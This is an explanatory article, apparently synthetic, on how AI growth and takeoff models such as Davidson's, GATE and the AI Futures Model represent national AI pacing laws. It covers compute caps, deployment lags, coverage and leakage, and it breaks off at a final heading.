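# Unilateral AI regulation in growth models that treat the world as one economy

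## How AI growth models work and how a law enters them

AI growth models are systems of equations that economists and forecasters use to estimate how fast artificial intelligence will improve and how it will affect economic output. They extend standard economic growth models, which explain how countries get richer, by adding computing power and AI research as causes of growth. Forecasters first used them to estimate when AI might be able to do most human work. In 2026, several forecasters used the same equations to estimate how many months of delay a given law would cause.

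Most AI growth models describe a single world economy, or a single leading developer that stands for all the others, but most laws are national. Anyone who wants to test an American or European law in such a model has to decide how to treat everyone the law doesn't bind, because the model doesn't represent them separately.

### Inputs, output and next year's inputs

In the textbook growth model, the inputs are capital (machines, buildings) and labour. A production rule, often a single equation, turns them into a year's output. People consume part of that output and invest the rest, which becomes new capital. Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital and produces 30 units of output. If people invest a fifth of the output, they add 6 units of capital. If 4 units wear out, the economy starts the next year with 102 units and produces a little more. To make a forecast, the modeller repeats this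 calculation for each year.

AI growth models add two inputs, research and compute. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment on AI systems. The research institute Epoch AI built one such model, *GATE* (2025). In it, money buys chips and research, the extra compute lets AI take over tasks that people now do, and output rises. Some of the new output then pays for more chips and research. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts, which hold only if the assumptions do, and trusts the general pattern more than the numbers.

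Counting chips alone would understate progress, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each chip. Modellers therefore use effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, supposes that one arithmetic operation with the algorithms of 2025 does the work of ten with those of 2020. A developer who kept the same chips throughout would then have ten times the effective compute. Davidson breaks the effective compute of the largest training run into algorithm quality, computing power per dollar, and dollars spent, and a law could affect any of the three.

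The measure is crude because it puts all progress on one scale, so a technique that makes an existing task cheaper counts the same as a discovery that makes a new task possible. *GATE* lists this among its limitations and notes that key thresholds could come earlier or later than a single index suggests.

### The research loop

Algorithms get better because people, and now AI systems, do research on them. Most of these models describe that process with some version of an equation from the economist Charles Jones:

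$$\text{growth rate of } S = \theta \, S^{-\phi} R^{\lambda}$$

Here $S$ is the quality of algorithms, $R$ is the research input, and $\theta$ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent $\phi$ describes how much harder new ideas get to find as the easy ones run out. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra research input helps. $R$ is measured in money in some models, such as GATE, and in compute in others. When $R$ is compute, $\lambda$ is the research elasticity, which is the percentage by which research speeds up when research compute rises by one percent.

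Suppose a developer has a fixed stock of chips, and its research takes 12 months to double the quality of its algorithms, which also doubles its effective compute. Suppose also that AI systems do the research, so doubling effective compute has the same effect as doubling research compute, and that the research elasticity is 0.5. Each doubling then makes research $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.41, times as fast, so the second doubling takes 8.5 months and the third takes 6.

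That version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The table puts it back in.

| Extra research that each doubling needs, compared with the one before | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| 20 percent | 12 months | 10.2 | 8.6 | 7.3 |
| 41 percent | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 60 percent | 12 months | 13.6 | 15.4 | 17.4 |

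The same loop speeds up when $\lambda$ is larger than $\phi$ and slows down when $\lambda$ is smaller, and a modest change in either number moves the developer from one row to another. Much of the disagreement about how suddenly AI will advance is about which row is right.

There is some evidence that the loop has started. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated in 2026 that the developer Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report the estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, along with METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. This supports the first step of the invented case, in which better AI speeds up research. It is only weak evidence for the later steps, because a single estimate of the speed doesn't show whether the next doubling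 will come sooner than the last.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating some research or work to automating nearly all of it. Modellers define its start and end differently, so a "delay to takeoff" in one model is not quite the same quantity as in another. Davidson measures takeoff from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100 percent. He acknowledges that the starting point is fairly arbitrary. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead uses milestones, the first of which is an AI that can replace a developer's whole coding staff.

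### A law as a changed number

A parameter is a number that the modeller sets before running the equations. In the invented case, the parameters were the 12 months, the elasticity of 0.5 and the size of the chip stock. Davidson's model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty lesser ones, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, and anyone can change them on a web page. When the blog's author did so, most changes moved the dates forward or back but left the shape of the curve alone. But when he set the parameter for how well many researchers can work in parallel to nearly zero, the explosive part of the curve disappeared.

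To model a law, modellers work out which number it would change, change it, run the equations again and compare the predicted dates. Larsen and Dean (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that a rule can slow AI development only by cutting one of the inputs or making developers use their inputs less efficiently.

A law enters these models most directly by changing investment. In *GATE*, a user can tax hardware, so that each dollar buys less compute, or cap the size of training runs.

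A second kind of rule lets developers keep their chips but limits the share of compute they may use for research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean propose a cap of 15 percent. Their example company uses 64 percent of its compute for such research, so the cap would cut its research compute to a little under a quarter of the former amount. At the invented elasticity of 0.5, research would run at about 48 percent of its old speed. The first doubling would take 25 months instead of 12, and later doublings would lengthen in the same proportion. For the real industry, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

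Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models one AI lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. If the lab gets more compute for safety by serving its customers less, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. They arrive later only if the compute comes from capability research. A law that requires more safety work could therefore enter the model as a large delay or as none at all, depending on which use of compute the lab cuts, and the law's text might not specify that.

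Translating a legal text into a number requires other judgments too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that American developers spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research that they publish. That leaves 5 percent for capability research. The forecasters expected some of the safety research to improve capabilities as well and counted that contribution as another 5 percent, so the model uses 10 percent.

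A law can also delay the use of new models. Under a "deployment lag" (elifland and romeo, 2026, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*), a developer may train a new model but must do its AI research with older ones for some months. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is no larger because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind. These estimates agree fairly well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so they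 don't independently confirm each other.

Delays like these are hard to guess without running the equations. Lifland also looked at a six-week postponement of one developer's next large training run while its other research continued. This would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

### Whose number is it?

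Each of these exercises changes a number that describes either the world or a single developer. In *GATE*, it describes the world. One imaginary planner decides how much of the world's output goes to chips, research and consumption, and the model measures output as gross world product. Davidson also uses world GDP, along with the fraction of the world's AI chips that the largest training run uses. The AI Futures Project's 2025 model follows a single developer.

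Suppose the US Congress capped the share of compute used for research at 15 percent. A one-economy model has a single set of totals and no borders, so it has only one research share for the whole world. The only way to represent the law in such a model is to lower that share, which caps research in Beijing and London as tightly as in San Francisco. Only a few models track two countries separately.

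The AI Futures Project discusses China in prose alongside its projections for American rules. It acknowledges that domestic rules don't control the capabilities of trailing countries, so nobody can be sure what pace is realistic to aim for.

Environmental economists faced the same problem decades ago and have terms for it. For example, an industry's factories might emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year, 60 in one country and 40 in its neighbour. If only the first country passes a pollution law, the law is unilateral, meaning that one jurisdiction adopts it while others do not. Its coverage share, the fraction of the relevant activity that it binds, is 60 percent.

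In response, some factories fit filters and cut 10 tonnes. One firm closes a plant that emitted another 10 tonnes and reopens it across the border, where it still emits 10 tonnes. Emissions have fallen by 20 tonnes at home and risen by 10 abroad. The leakage rate is the rise abroad divided by the fall at home, or 50 percent. World emissions have fallen by 10 tonnes, although the home statistics show a fall of 20. The rate can exceed 100 percent. UC Davis' *What is Carbon Leakage?* points out that a plant may pollute more after moving to a country with laxer rules, which can raise total emissions.

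Leakage can also occur without anything relocating. The *Fourth Assessment Report* of the IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate science, explains that when some countries restrict emissions, they buy less fossil fuel, which lowers the world price and leads countries without restrictions to burn more.

Definitions of leakage differ in which emissions they count. The IPCC's wording divides the whole increase in emissions abroad by the reduction at home. The International Energy Agency's definition, quoted in *Carbon leakage* by the Brussels research centre CEESE, counts only the increase that results from the policy. The second is safer for AI, because China's emissions grew for many years largely because its economy grew, and its AI compute might well grow whatever Washington does. For AI, then, the leakage rate is the increase in an activity abroad that a rule causes, divided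 by the reduction it causes at home. Measuring it requires comparing the world with the rule to the world without it, rather than this year to last year.

Coverage is easier to observe. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026). An American rule on all of that compute would cover about 90 percent of the two countries' total, but a smaller share of the world's, and the share for research compute alone could be different. Even if a law covers most AI activity when it takes effect, the leakage rate can be high if activity can easily move or start up elsewhere.

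In the factory example, only production crossed the border. With AI, investment, compute, people and knowledge can all cross it. Investors can fund a developer in another country, a company can build its next data centre there, and researchers can emigrate. Knowledge differs from the other three because a country whose secrets leak abroad still has them.

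## Three models and what each adds together

Whether a model can show these movements depends on what its builders added together. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, Epoch AI's GATE and the AI Futures Project's AI Futures Model have similar equations for research, but they differ in whose money and chips they count and in who decides how much to invest. The same law therefore has to be represented by a different number in each model. The American law from the previous section, which caps research at 15 percent of a developer's compute, is a good test case because only the AI Futures Model has a number that closely matches it.

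### The largest training run in the world

Davidson published the Full Takeoff Model in 2023. Its forecasts are out of date, but Epoch AI's later model, GATE, borrowed its method of linking compute to automation.

Davidson wanted to know how long takeoff, as he defines it, would last. He starts by estimating how much effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, and AI that can do all of them. His median estimate for all tasks is $10^{36}$ arithmetic operations, according to *GATE*. In his own summary, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he guesses that training AI to do all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do 20 percent, which puts the requirement for 20 percent at $10^{32}$. He interpolates for the percentages in between. If the steps were even, every tenfold increase in effective compute would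 let AI do another 20 percent of tasks.

He then simulates how quickly the largest training run grows:

$$E = S \times H \times M$$

$E$ is the run's effective compute, and the other letters are the three factors from the previous section: algorithm quality ($S$), computing power per dollar ($H$) and dollars spent ($M$). Research raises $S$ and $H$, each following an equation like Jones's. Davidson looked at graphics chips from 2006 to 2022 and estimated that each doubling of research input eventually leads to roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar.

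AI speeds up this growth well before it can do everything. Once it can do some of the tasks in hardware and software research, both go faster, which makes the next AI better at research. Spending also accelerates as full automation gets closer. With these effects included, the model's median prediction for the step from 20 to 100 percent is three years, according to the abstract published by Open Philanthropy, the funder where Davidson worked. To cover a 10,000-fold gap in that time, effective compute would have to grow about 22-fold a year.

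Suppose, using invented numbers, that over the three years algorithms get 50 times better, a dollar buys 8 times as much computing power, and developers spend 25 times as much on the largest run. Together these multiply to 10,000. If a law froze spending on training runs at the start, algorithms and hardware alone would improve 400-fold in three years. At the same pace, they would need another 1.6 years to cover the remaining factor of 25, so takeoff would last 4.6 years. In the full model it would last even longer, because AI would also be slower to take over research tasks.

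Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* takes as inputs how fast spending grows and how much faster it grows once AI's value is obvious. These are set by the modeller, not by investors' decisions within the model, and users can adjust both. To represent a law, a user could lower the growth of training budgets, the fraction of the world's chips that goes to the largest run, or research spending. The model has no exact counterpart to the 15 percent cap. The closest input is spending on algorithm research, and the user would have to guess how much a cap on compute reduces what that spending achieves.

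Output and chips are world totals, but the training run is the largest one anywhere, whoever pays for it. If a law limits American training runs and a foreign developer then carries out a bigger one, the foreign run becomes the largest and $E$ keeps rising. A user who models the law by freezing $M$ therefore assumes that no foreign developer exceeds the American limit.

### A planner for the world economy

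Epoch AI starts *GATE* with world output of $110 trillion a year, 3.6 billion workers, $450 trillion of buildings, machines and other capital, and $200 billion a year of spending on compute. The paper uses countries as data for worldwide figures like these. To set population growth, for instance, Epoch AI averaged across high-, middle- and low-income countries, giving richer countries more weight.

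The stock of compute changes like any other stock of machines:

$$\dot{Q} = I H - \delta Q, \qquad C = Q S$$

$Q$ is the stock of compute and $\dot{Q}$ is how fast it grows. $I$ is spending on new chips, minus the extra cost of building in a hurry. As in Davidson's model, $H$ is computing power per dollar and $S$ is the quality of algorithms. $\delta$ is the share of compute that breaks or becomes obsolete each year, which Epoch AI puts at about 30 percent. $C$ is effective compute.

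In the two equations, a better algorithm improves every chip that developers already own, while a better chip design helps only when they buy new chips. So a law that slows algorithm research affects the whole stock of chips right away, while a law against buying chips works gradually. Even if nobody in the world bought another chip, about half the compute would remain two years later.

More compute lets AI do more tasks, along a curve that rises in a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale:

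$$f = f_0 + (1-f_0)\,\frac{\log C_T - \log C_{\text{start}}}{\log C_{\text{full}} - \log C_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of tasks that AI can do, and $C_T$ is the capability of the best model, measured by the effective compute that went into it. The share starts at $f_0$, 10 percent by default. It begins to rise when $C_T$ reaches $C_{\text{start}}$, about $10^{30.6}$ operations, and reaches 100 percent at $C_{\text{full}}$, $10^{36.5}$ operations. Between those points, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates about another 15 percent of tasks, compared with roughly 20 percent under Davidson's guess.

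The tasks then go into a production rule:

$$Y = A\,W^{1-\alpha}K^{\alpha}$$

$Y$ is world output, $K$ is ordinary capital, $A$ is a constant for general technology, and $\alpha$ is 0.35 by default. $W$ combines all the work that people and AI systems do. The tasks in $W$ depend on each other, so even a huge amount of one kind of work raises output by only a limited amount. In the paper's example, which assumes slightly milder bottlenecks than the model usually does, output would rise 2.25-fold if a third of all tasks suddenly had unlimited labour.

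The model's imaginary planner divides each year's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital, and divides compute between training models and running them. The aim is to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-(\beta-g)t}\,\frac{c(t)^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}\,dt$$

This is the total benefit people get from consumption, $c$, over all future years. Later benefits count for less, at a discount rate $\beta$ of 5 percent a year. Population grows at rate $g$. The exponent $\eta$ determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. A computer finds the best plan by starting with a guess for every year and repeatedly adjusting it in whatever direction raises the total.

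This creates two problems for testing a law. The planner knows the future unless the user turns on an option for uncertainty, so a cap that starts in five years changes investment today. The model also runs in one-year steps by default, so a user would have to rescale it to include a 60-day waiting period.

#### How much the planner invests

The planner also invests far more than people actually do. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with the default settings, the best plan for 2025 spends $25 trillion on AI, more than a hundred times the $200 billion of compute spending in the starting values. Assuming that AI companies capture only part of the benefits of their research, and that investors are unsure how much work AI will ever be able to do, lowered AI investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, still far above the actual level. Potlogea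 and Ho suggest several possible explanations for the rest of the gap, including that investors expect future regulation or punitive taxes, but they don't know which matters most.

So a user who adds a law to GATE measures its effect against a baseline in which investment is already trillions too high. This makes the model poor at estimating how many months of delay a law would cause. It is more useful for identifying the direction of a law's effect and the part of the economy through which it acts.

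In a review published by Epoch AI, an outside reviewer calls the planner a reasonable place to start but notes that it limits which policy questions the model can answer. The reviewer wanted Epoch AI to add taxes and subsidies and study how they change the growth paths. The reviewer also thinks slowing AI down could be good for society, because companies ignore some of the harm they might do, such as losing control of weapons. But the planner's total includes only consumption, so any law that restricts an otherwise optimal plan can only make the people in the model worse off, whatever dangers it prevents in reality.

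Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper, thought it shows better than earlier takeoff models how revenue from AI pays for more chip factories. This is useful for studying a national law, because investment can cross borders. However, the model has only one pool of money for the whole world, so investment can grow or shrink but can't move to another country.

Epoch AI's paper says that its planner setup leaves out market structure and strategic behaviour among AI firms, so the model can't show how a concentrated market would affect a firm's decision to hold back a new capability or release it sooner. The paper's discussion of limitations doesn't mention national borders, though it does note that the model omits obstacles to workers moving from place to place.

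#### Which numbers stand for a law

The paper suggests that users try hardware taxes, caps on training runs, and taxes or subsidies for research. Its tables of settings include neither a hardware tax nor a cap, so a user has to add them or adjust a similar setting.

The setting closest to a hardware tax is computing power per dollar, $H$. A 25 percent tax means a dollar buys only 80 percent as much compute, so the user could lower $H$ by a fifth. But the model would then overstate the damage to the rest of the economy, because a government can spend the tax it collects, whereas in the altered model the money disappears.

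A research tax can be modeled with a setting that reduces the return the planner expects from research. Potlogea and Ho found that this reduction barely changed investment in the first year, so a law modeled this way may seem to have very little effect at first.

A cap on training runs is easier to define, but even within the growth model, developers can partly get around it by running an AI model for longer on each problem. Under the default settings, this can make up for about 316 times as much training compute. Suppose a law caps training runs at $10^{32}$ operations. AI could then do about 32 percent of tasks with training alone and about 70 percent with the longest possible running times, although the hardest of those tasks would take 100,000 times as much compute to run as they would with a big enough AI model. Much of the cap's effect would therefore be to make AI expensive to use,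 and that effect would weaken as chips got cheaper.

GATE cannot directly represent the 15 percent cap on research compute. It divides compute between training and running AI on the economy's tasks, with no separate category for experiments, and its input to research is money. A user would have to translate the cap into a cut in research spending.

In the previous section's invented case, the cap cut research compute by about three quarters, and an elasticity of 0.5 left research at 48 percent of its old speed. In GATE, Epoch AI's default exponent for research spending is 0.14. It comes from an estimate of 0.4 for how strongly extra human effort speeds up progress on the chess program Stockfish, multiplied by 0.35 for how strongly extra money increases that effort. If spending fell by the same proportion as compute did in the invented case, algorithm research in GATE would continue at 82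 percent of its old speed.

Much of this difference comes from measuring research in money instead of compute, but it also reflects a more basic choice about what drives AI progress. In GATE's default settings, ideas get harder to find so quickly that algorithm research would slow down even if spending rose in step with algorithm quality. Potlogea and Ho say that the model can't produce a "software intelligence explosion" as people usually describe it, in which AI improves itself very fast without much change in the wider economy. Many recent proposals for pacing, or deliberately running frontier research below its maximum speed, are meant to prevent such an explosion.

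### One leading developer

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025 and revised in 2026, is about that possibility. It models the leading AI developer rather than the world economy, so the people, chips and AI systems in it all belong to one company.

Research in the model consists of running experiments. Somebody has to write the code for them, they use up compute, and somebody has to choose which ones are worth running. The forecasters call skill at choosing "research taste". In simplified form:

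$$\text{research effort} = \text{taste} \times F(\text{coding labour},\ \text{experiment compute})$$

$F$ is the number of experiments the company completes. Coders and chips can't fully replace each other in running experiments, so a company with unlimited AI coders would still have to wait for chips.

This research effort is the input to the research loop from the previous section. Each new AI writes more of the code and eventually chooses experiments better than people do, which increases research effort in the next round.

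Two milestones matter for the simulated laws below. A Superhuman AI Researcher is as good as the best humans at AI research and fully automates it. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, can automate nearly all white-collar work.

The model's builders set the growth of compute in advance, so nobody in the model decides how much to invest. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) builds a variant in which compute grows by about 180 percent a year. He points out that compute growth doesn't respond to AI progress in either the original or his variant, which he considers reasonable for about two years unless the market crashes.

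The 15 percent cap fits the AI Futures Model well, since experiment compute is one of its inputs. But the model can't calculate how the cap would change investment. A company allowed to use only 15 percent of its chips for research might sell more services and buy more chips with the revenue, or its investors might decide that the chips are now worth less and put their money elsewhere. A user who expects investment to change has to work out the new path separately and enter it by hand. GATE does model investment, but only for the world as a whole.

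The forecasts also depend heavily on how fast AI acquires research taste. The AI Futures Project assumes that it improves by three standard deviations for each year's worth of progress at the 2025 pace, enough to take an AI from the level of an average researcher to the top 1 percent. ronbodkin doubts that this rate applies to every kind of taste. He thinks AI will learn quickly which small experiments will also work at a larger scale, because developers can measure that. Skill at judging whether a good score means a model is more useful is harder to measure, so he assumes it improves by only half a standard deviation a year.

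His variant reaches TED-AI in February 2029 with the slower assumption and in June 2027 with three standard deviations for both skills. The second date is close to the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. The 20-month difference comes from one disputed number, and it is longer than the delay from any law forecasters have run through the model so far.

ronbodkin's variant also includes the hours of human researchers, who write code, judge experiments and supervise AI systems. He uses this to consider a requirement that people understand the research and answer for it. Such a rule would give researchers more work without touching the company's chips.

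### Who obeys in the simulated rules

Forecasters have used the AI Futures Model to test several rules for pacing AI. Most of these rules respond to proposals by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. The table lists the estimates for each rule and the companies that would have to follow it.

| Rule | Who would follow it | What it delays | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
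| Postpone one large training run by six weeks | Anthropic, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | Anthropic, throughout takeoff | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks | Lifland |
| The same | The same | Nearly all white-collar work | 4 weeks | Lifland |
| The same | The same | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
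| Wait 60 to 90 days | Frontier AI companies, by law | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| The same | The same | Nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| Wait 60 days | The same | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Cap capability research at 15 percent of compute | AI companies in general | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

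The rules bind different groups of companies, but the model always tracks the leading developer. It therefore treats a 14-day wait adopted by Anthropic alone as a wait by the leader. If another company is ahead of Anthropic, or only a few weeks behind, the wait may hardly change the date when the world first gets such an AI. For a rule that binds every American company, the simulation is right as long as no foreign company catches up during the delay.

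A waiting period delays later milestones more than earlier ones. With a 14-day wait, the delay grows from two weeks at the first milestone in the table to 37 days at the last.

A 60-day wait for the newest AI slows research more as AI progress speeds up. Suppose AI does the research, its effective compute doubles every 12 months, and the research elasticity is again 0.5. An AI that is 60 days old has about 11 percent less effective compute than the newest one, so using it slows research by about 6 percent. Later in takeoff, effective compute might double every 60 days. The older AI would then have half the effective compute of the newest, and using it would slow research by 29 percent.

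Longer waits cause somewhat less delay per day of waiting. In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait causes about 2.6 days of delay for each day waited, and a 60-day wait causes 2.1. This is probably because a longer wait slows progress, so the models that companies are keeping out of their research aren't as far ahead as they would otherwise be.

Lifland acknowledges that his estimate for the 60- to 90-day wait also depends on generous assumptions, namely that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might be able to release a series of modest upgrades and use each of them immediately. That would shorten the real delay even if every company obeyed. But Amodei also wants an agency to have the power to lengthen the wait substantially.

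The six-week postponement achieves much less than any of the waiting periods, probably because it happens only once and doesn't stop other research. Researchers keep improving the algorithms while the training run is on hold, so the run starts late but uses better algorithms. Under a waiting period, however, the company is always using older AI for its research. Lifland notes that even Anthropic's 14-day wait would matter more than the postponement if the company kept to it throughout takeoff.

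Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risks. None of these measures would come close to gaining that much time. A 60-day wait gives about a third of a year, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form wouldn't provide the time he hopes for.

The 15 percent cap is the only rule in the table that reaches a year. It cuts the compute available for experiments from the day it starts, when AI is still improving relatively slowly, and throughout takeoff. Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of their proposal.

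The estimate also depends on the starting date of January 2027, only six months before the AI Futures Project's median forecast for TED-AI. If a legislature took a year to pass the cap and bring it into force, the model's median company would already have automated nearly all white-collar work. A strict law enacted late could achieve less than a mild one enacted in time, and a single figure for the cap's effect doesn't show this.

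Larsen and Dean count any use of compute that makes AI more capable as research, even if it also makes AI safer. They include the part of customer service that feeds back into training, because companies can learn from what customers ask. A law with a narrower definition would leave more of the research loop running, so the user would have to enter a number higher than 15 percent.

The AI Futures Project doesn't think domestic rules are enough. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He makes this argument alongside the simulated delays, which describe how long the leader takes, though he links to an example in the project's policy explorer, which has separate American and Chinese developers.

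Larsen and Dean address their cap to AI companies, which could adopt it before any law required it. A company that did so alone would risk falling behind, so they also want each company to report how it uses its compute and have an independent auditor check the report. Competitors could then see whether a company had slowed down as it claimed, and might be more willing to slow down themselves.

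## What goes wrong when a national rule is entered as a world rule

By late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help "pace" the industry. Hajdari (2026) reported in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* that China showed no sign of wanting to slow down. A law granting the petition would bind companies in one country, but a forecaster using a one-economy model would have to apply it to the whole world.

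Some of the error from entering a national rule as a world rule is arithmetic, and the forecaster can correct it before running the model. Changing the inputs can't fix the rest, because a single world total doesn't show what each country has.

### Coverage and leakage

Let the world's research compute be 1. A law covers a share $s$ of it, and the developers it covers cut their research compute by a fraction $c$. Research compute at home then falls by $sc$. At a leakage rate of $L$, research compute abroad rises by $L$ times that amount, so the world is left with

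$$1 - sc + L\,sc = 1 - s\,c\,(1-L)$$

A one-economy model has no $s$ or $L$, so the world's remaining compute is $1-c$. In either case, the new speed of research is the remaining compute raised to the power of the research elasticity.

For the United States, a reasonable starting value of $s$ is 0.75. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that in 2024 the country had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips, China 15 percent, and everyone else 10 percent. Suppose research compute is divided the same way, a law makes American developers cut theirs by 40 percent, and the elasticity is 0.5.

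The one-economy model applies the law everywhere, so it cuts the world's research compute by 40 percent. Research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so research slows by 22.5 percent and a year's work finishes 3.5 months late. But the law covers only three quarters of the world's research compute, so the true cut is 30 percent. Research then slows by 16 percent, and the same work finishes 2.3 months late. If a quarter of the lost compute reappears abroad, research slows by only 12 percent and the delay falls to 1.6 months.

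The error is far larger for a small jurisdiction. If a country with 5 percent of the world's research compute passes the same law, the one-economy model still predicts that research will slow by 22.5 percent, because it does not distinguish between countries. In fact, the world loses 2 percent of its research compute, research slows by 1 percent, and a year's work finishes about four days late.

| Leakage rate | World research compute left, law covering 75 percent | Slowdown, law covering 75 percent | Slowdown, law covering 5 percent |
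|---|---|---|---|
| −50 percent | 55 percent | 25.8 percent | 1.5 percent |
| −33 percent | 60 percent | 22.5 percent | 1.3 percent |
| 0 | 70 percent | 16.3 percent | 1.0 percent |
| 25 percent | 77.5 percent | 12.0 percent | 0.8 percent |
| 100 percent | 100 percent | 0 | 0 |
| One-economy forecast | 60 percent | 22.5 percent | 22.5 percent |

The same correction applies to the 15 percent cap. In the invented case, the first doubling of algorithm quality took 25 months under the cap instead of 12. If only American developers obey it and there is no leakage, research runs at 65 percent of its old speed and the first doubling takes about 18 months. With 25 percent leakage, it takes about 16.

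A forecaster who enters a national rule as a world rule assumes that $L = -(1-s)/s$, because the two expressions are equal only at that value. For the United States, $L$ would have to be −1/3, meaning that foreigners give up one chip's worth of research for every three that American developers give up. Everyone else would then be making the same 40 percent cut without a law. For the small country, $L$ would have to be −19.

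Coverage can also change while a law is in force. Nordhaus (2011) reports in *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* that the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 treaty limiting greenhouse gas emissions, originally covered 66 percent of world emissions. By 2010 it covered about a third, because the United States had withdrawn and developing countries had grown quickly. He expected strict enforcement mainly in the countries and industries within the European Union's trading scheme, which accounted for only about 8 percent of world emissions. An American AI law would similarly cover a shrinking share of the world's compute if compute grew faster abroad than at home, even without leakage.

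All of this is easy to fix. A user of a one-economy model who expects 75 percent coverage and 25 percent leakage can enter a cut of 22.5 percent instead of 40 percent, and can enter a separate coverage figure for each later year. The corrected model will have roughly the right amount of compute, but it will still treat that compute as a single stock.

### The largest project matters more than the total

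The AI Futures Project argues that the important quantity is the compute a country concentrates in a single project. It estimates that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute (not all of which it used for AI), OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. In its scenario, China pools most of its chips in one national project with 10 percent of world compute, while the leading American project has 15 to 20 percent. America would then have five times as many chips as China, but its leading project would be at most twice the size of China's.

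In that scenario, the 40 percent cut shrinks the American project from 15 to 20 percent of the original world total to 9 to 12 percent, while the Chinese project stays at 10 percent. If the American project started at 15 percent, the Chinese project becomes the largest, with two thirds as much compute as the American project had before the cut. If the American project started at 20 percent, it remains the largest, with 60 percent of its former compute. Assuming the two projects have equally good algorithms, research at the frontier slows by 18 to 22.5 percent.

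That is more than the 16 percent from the coverage formula, and at the upper end it matches the uncorrected one-economy forecast. Under a stricter law, the formula gives the larger slowdown. With a 90 percent cut and no leakage, it gives a 43 percent slowdown in research. But once the American project is smaller than the Chinese one, further cuts don't affect the largest project, so research at the frontier slows by at most 29 percent.

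A law that covers very little of the world's compute can have a large effect if it binds the leading developer. A company with 7 percent of that compute could be running the best project. A rule that bound only that company would slow the frontier until the runner-up passed it, but the coverage formula would put the effect near zero.

Counting only the largest project leaves out the ideas that smaller projects contribute. The AI Futures Project thinks that American and Chinese companies constantly learn each other's methods by studying published papers, talking to each other's models and hiring each other's researchers. The speed of frontier progress therefore depends partly on the leader's chips and partly on everyone's research, and a single world total doesn't separate the two.

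### Research speeds up at a different rate in each country

Averaging two countries also gives the wrong dates when progress speeds up further progress. Suppose two countries are cut off from each other and have equally good algorithms and equal research compute. In both, AI does the research, and the first three doublings of algorithm quality take 12, 8.5 and 6 months, as in the first section's invented example. One country then cuts its research compute by 40 percent.

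The unregulated country completes its third doubling after 26.5 months, as it would have without the law. The regulated country takes 34 months. A one-economy model with the coverage correction, now 50 percent, predicts 29.6 months. That matches neither country, and the world as a whole completes its third doubling three months earlier than the model predicts.

The gap between the countries also keeps growing. When the unregulated country completes its third doubling, its algorithms are twice as good as its rival's. About seven months later, they are four times as good. If each doubling needed 41 percent more research than the one before, progress wouldn't accelerate in either country, and the gap would widen much more slowly. After three years, algorithms would be eight times as good as at the start in the unregulated country and five times as good in the other. Assumptions about the research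 loop therefore affect how far apart the two countries end up, while in a one-economy model they affect only dates.

Revenue and hardware can add to this. A model by RAND, an American research organisation, tracks the gaps between two competing economies in the quality of their technology, how intensively they use it, and how much hardware they have. These gaps affect each other, and RAND uses the model to study when a temporary lead turns into a lasting limit on the rival's ability to compete. A model of a single economy has no such gaps to study.

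### Who gets there first

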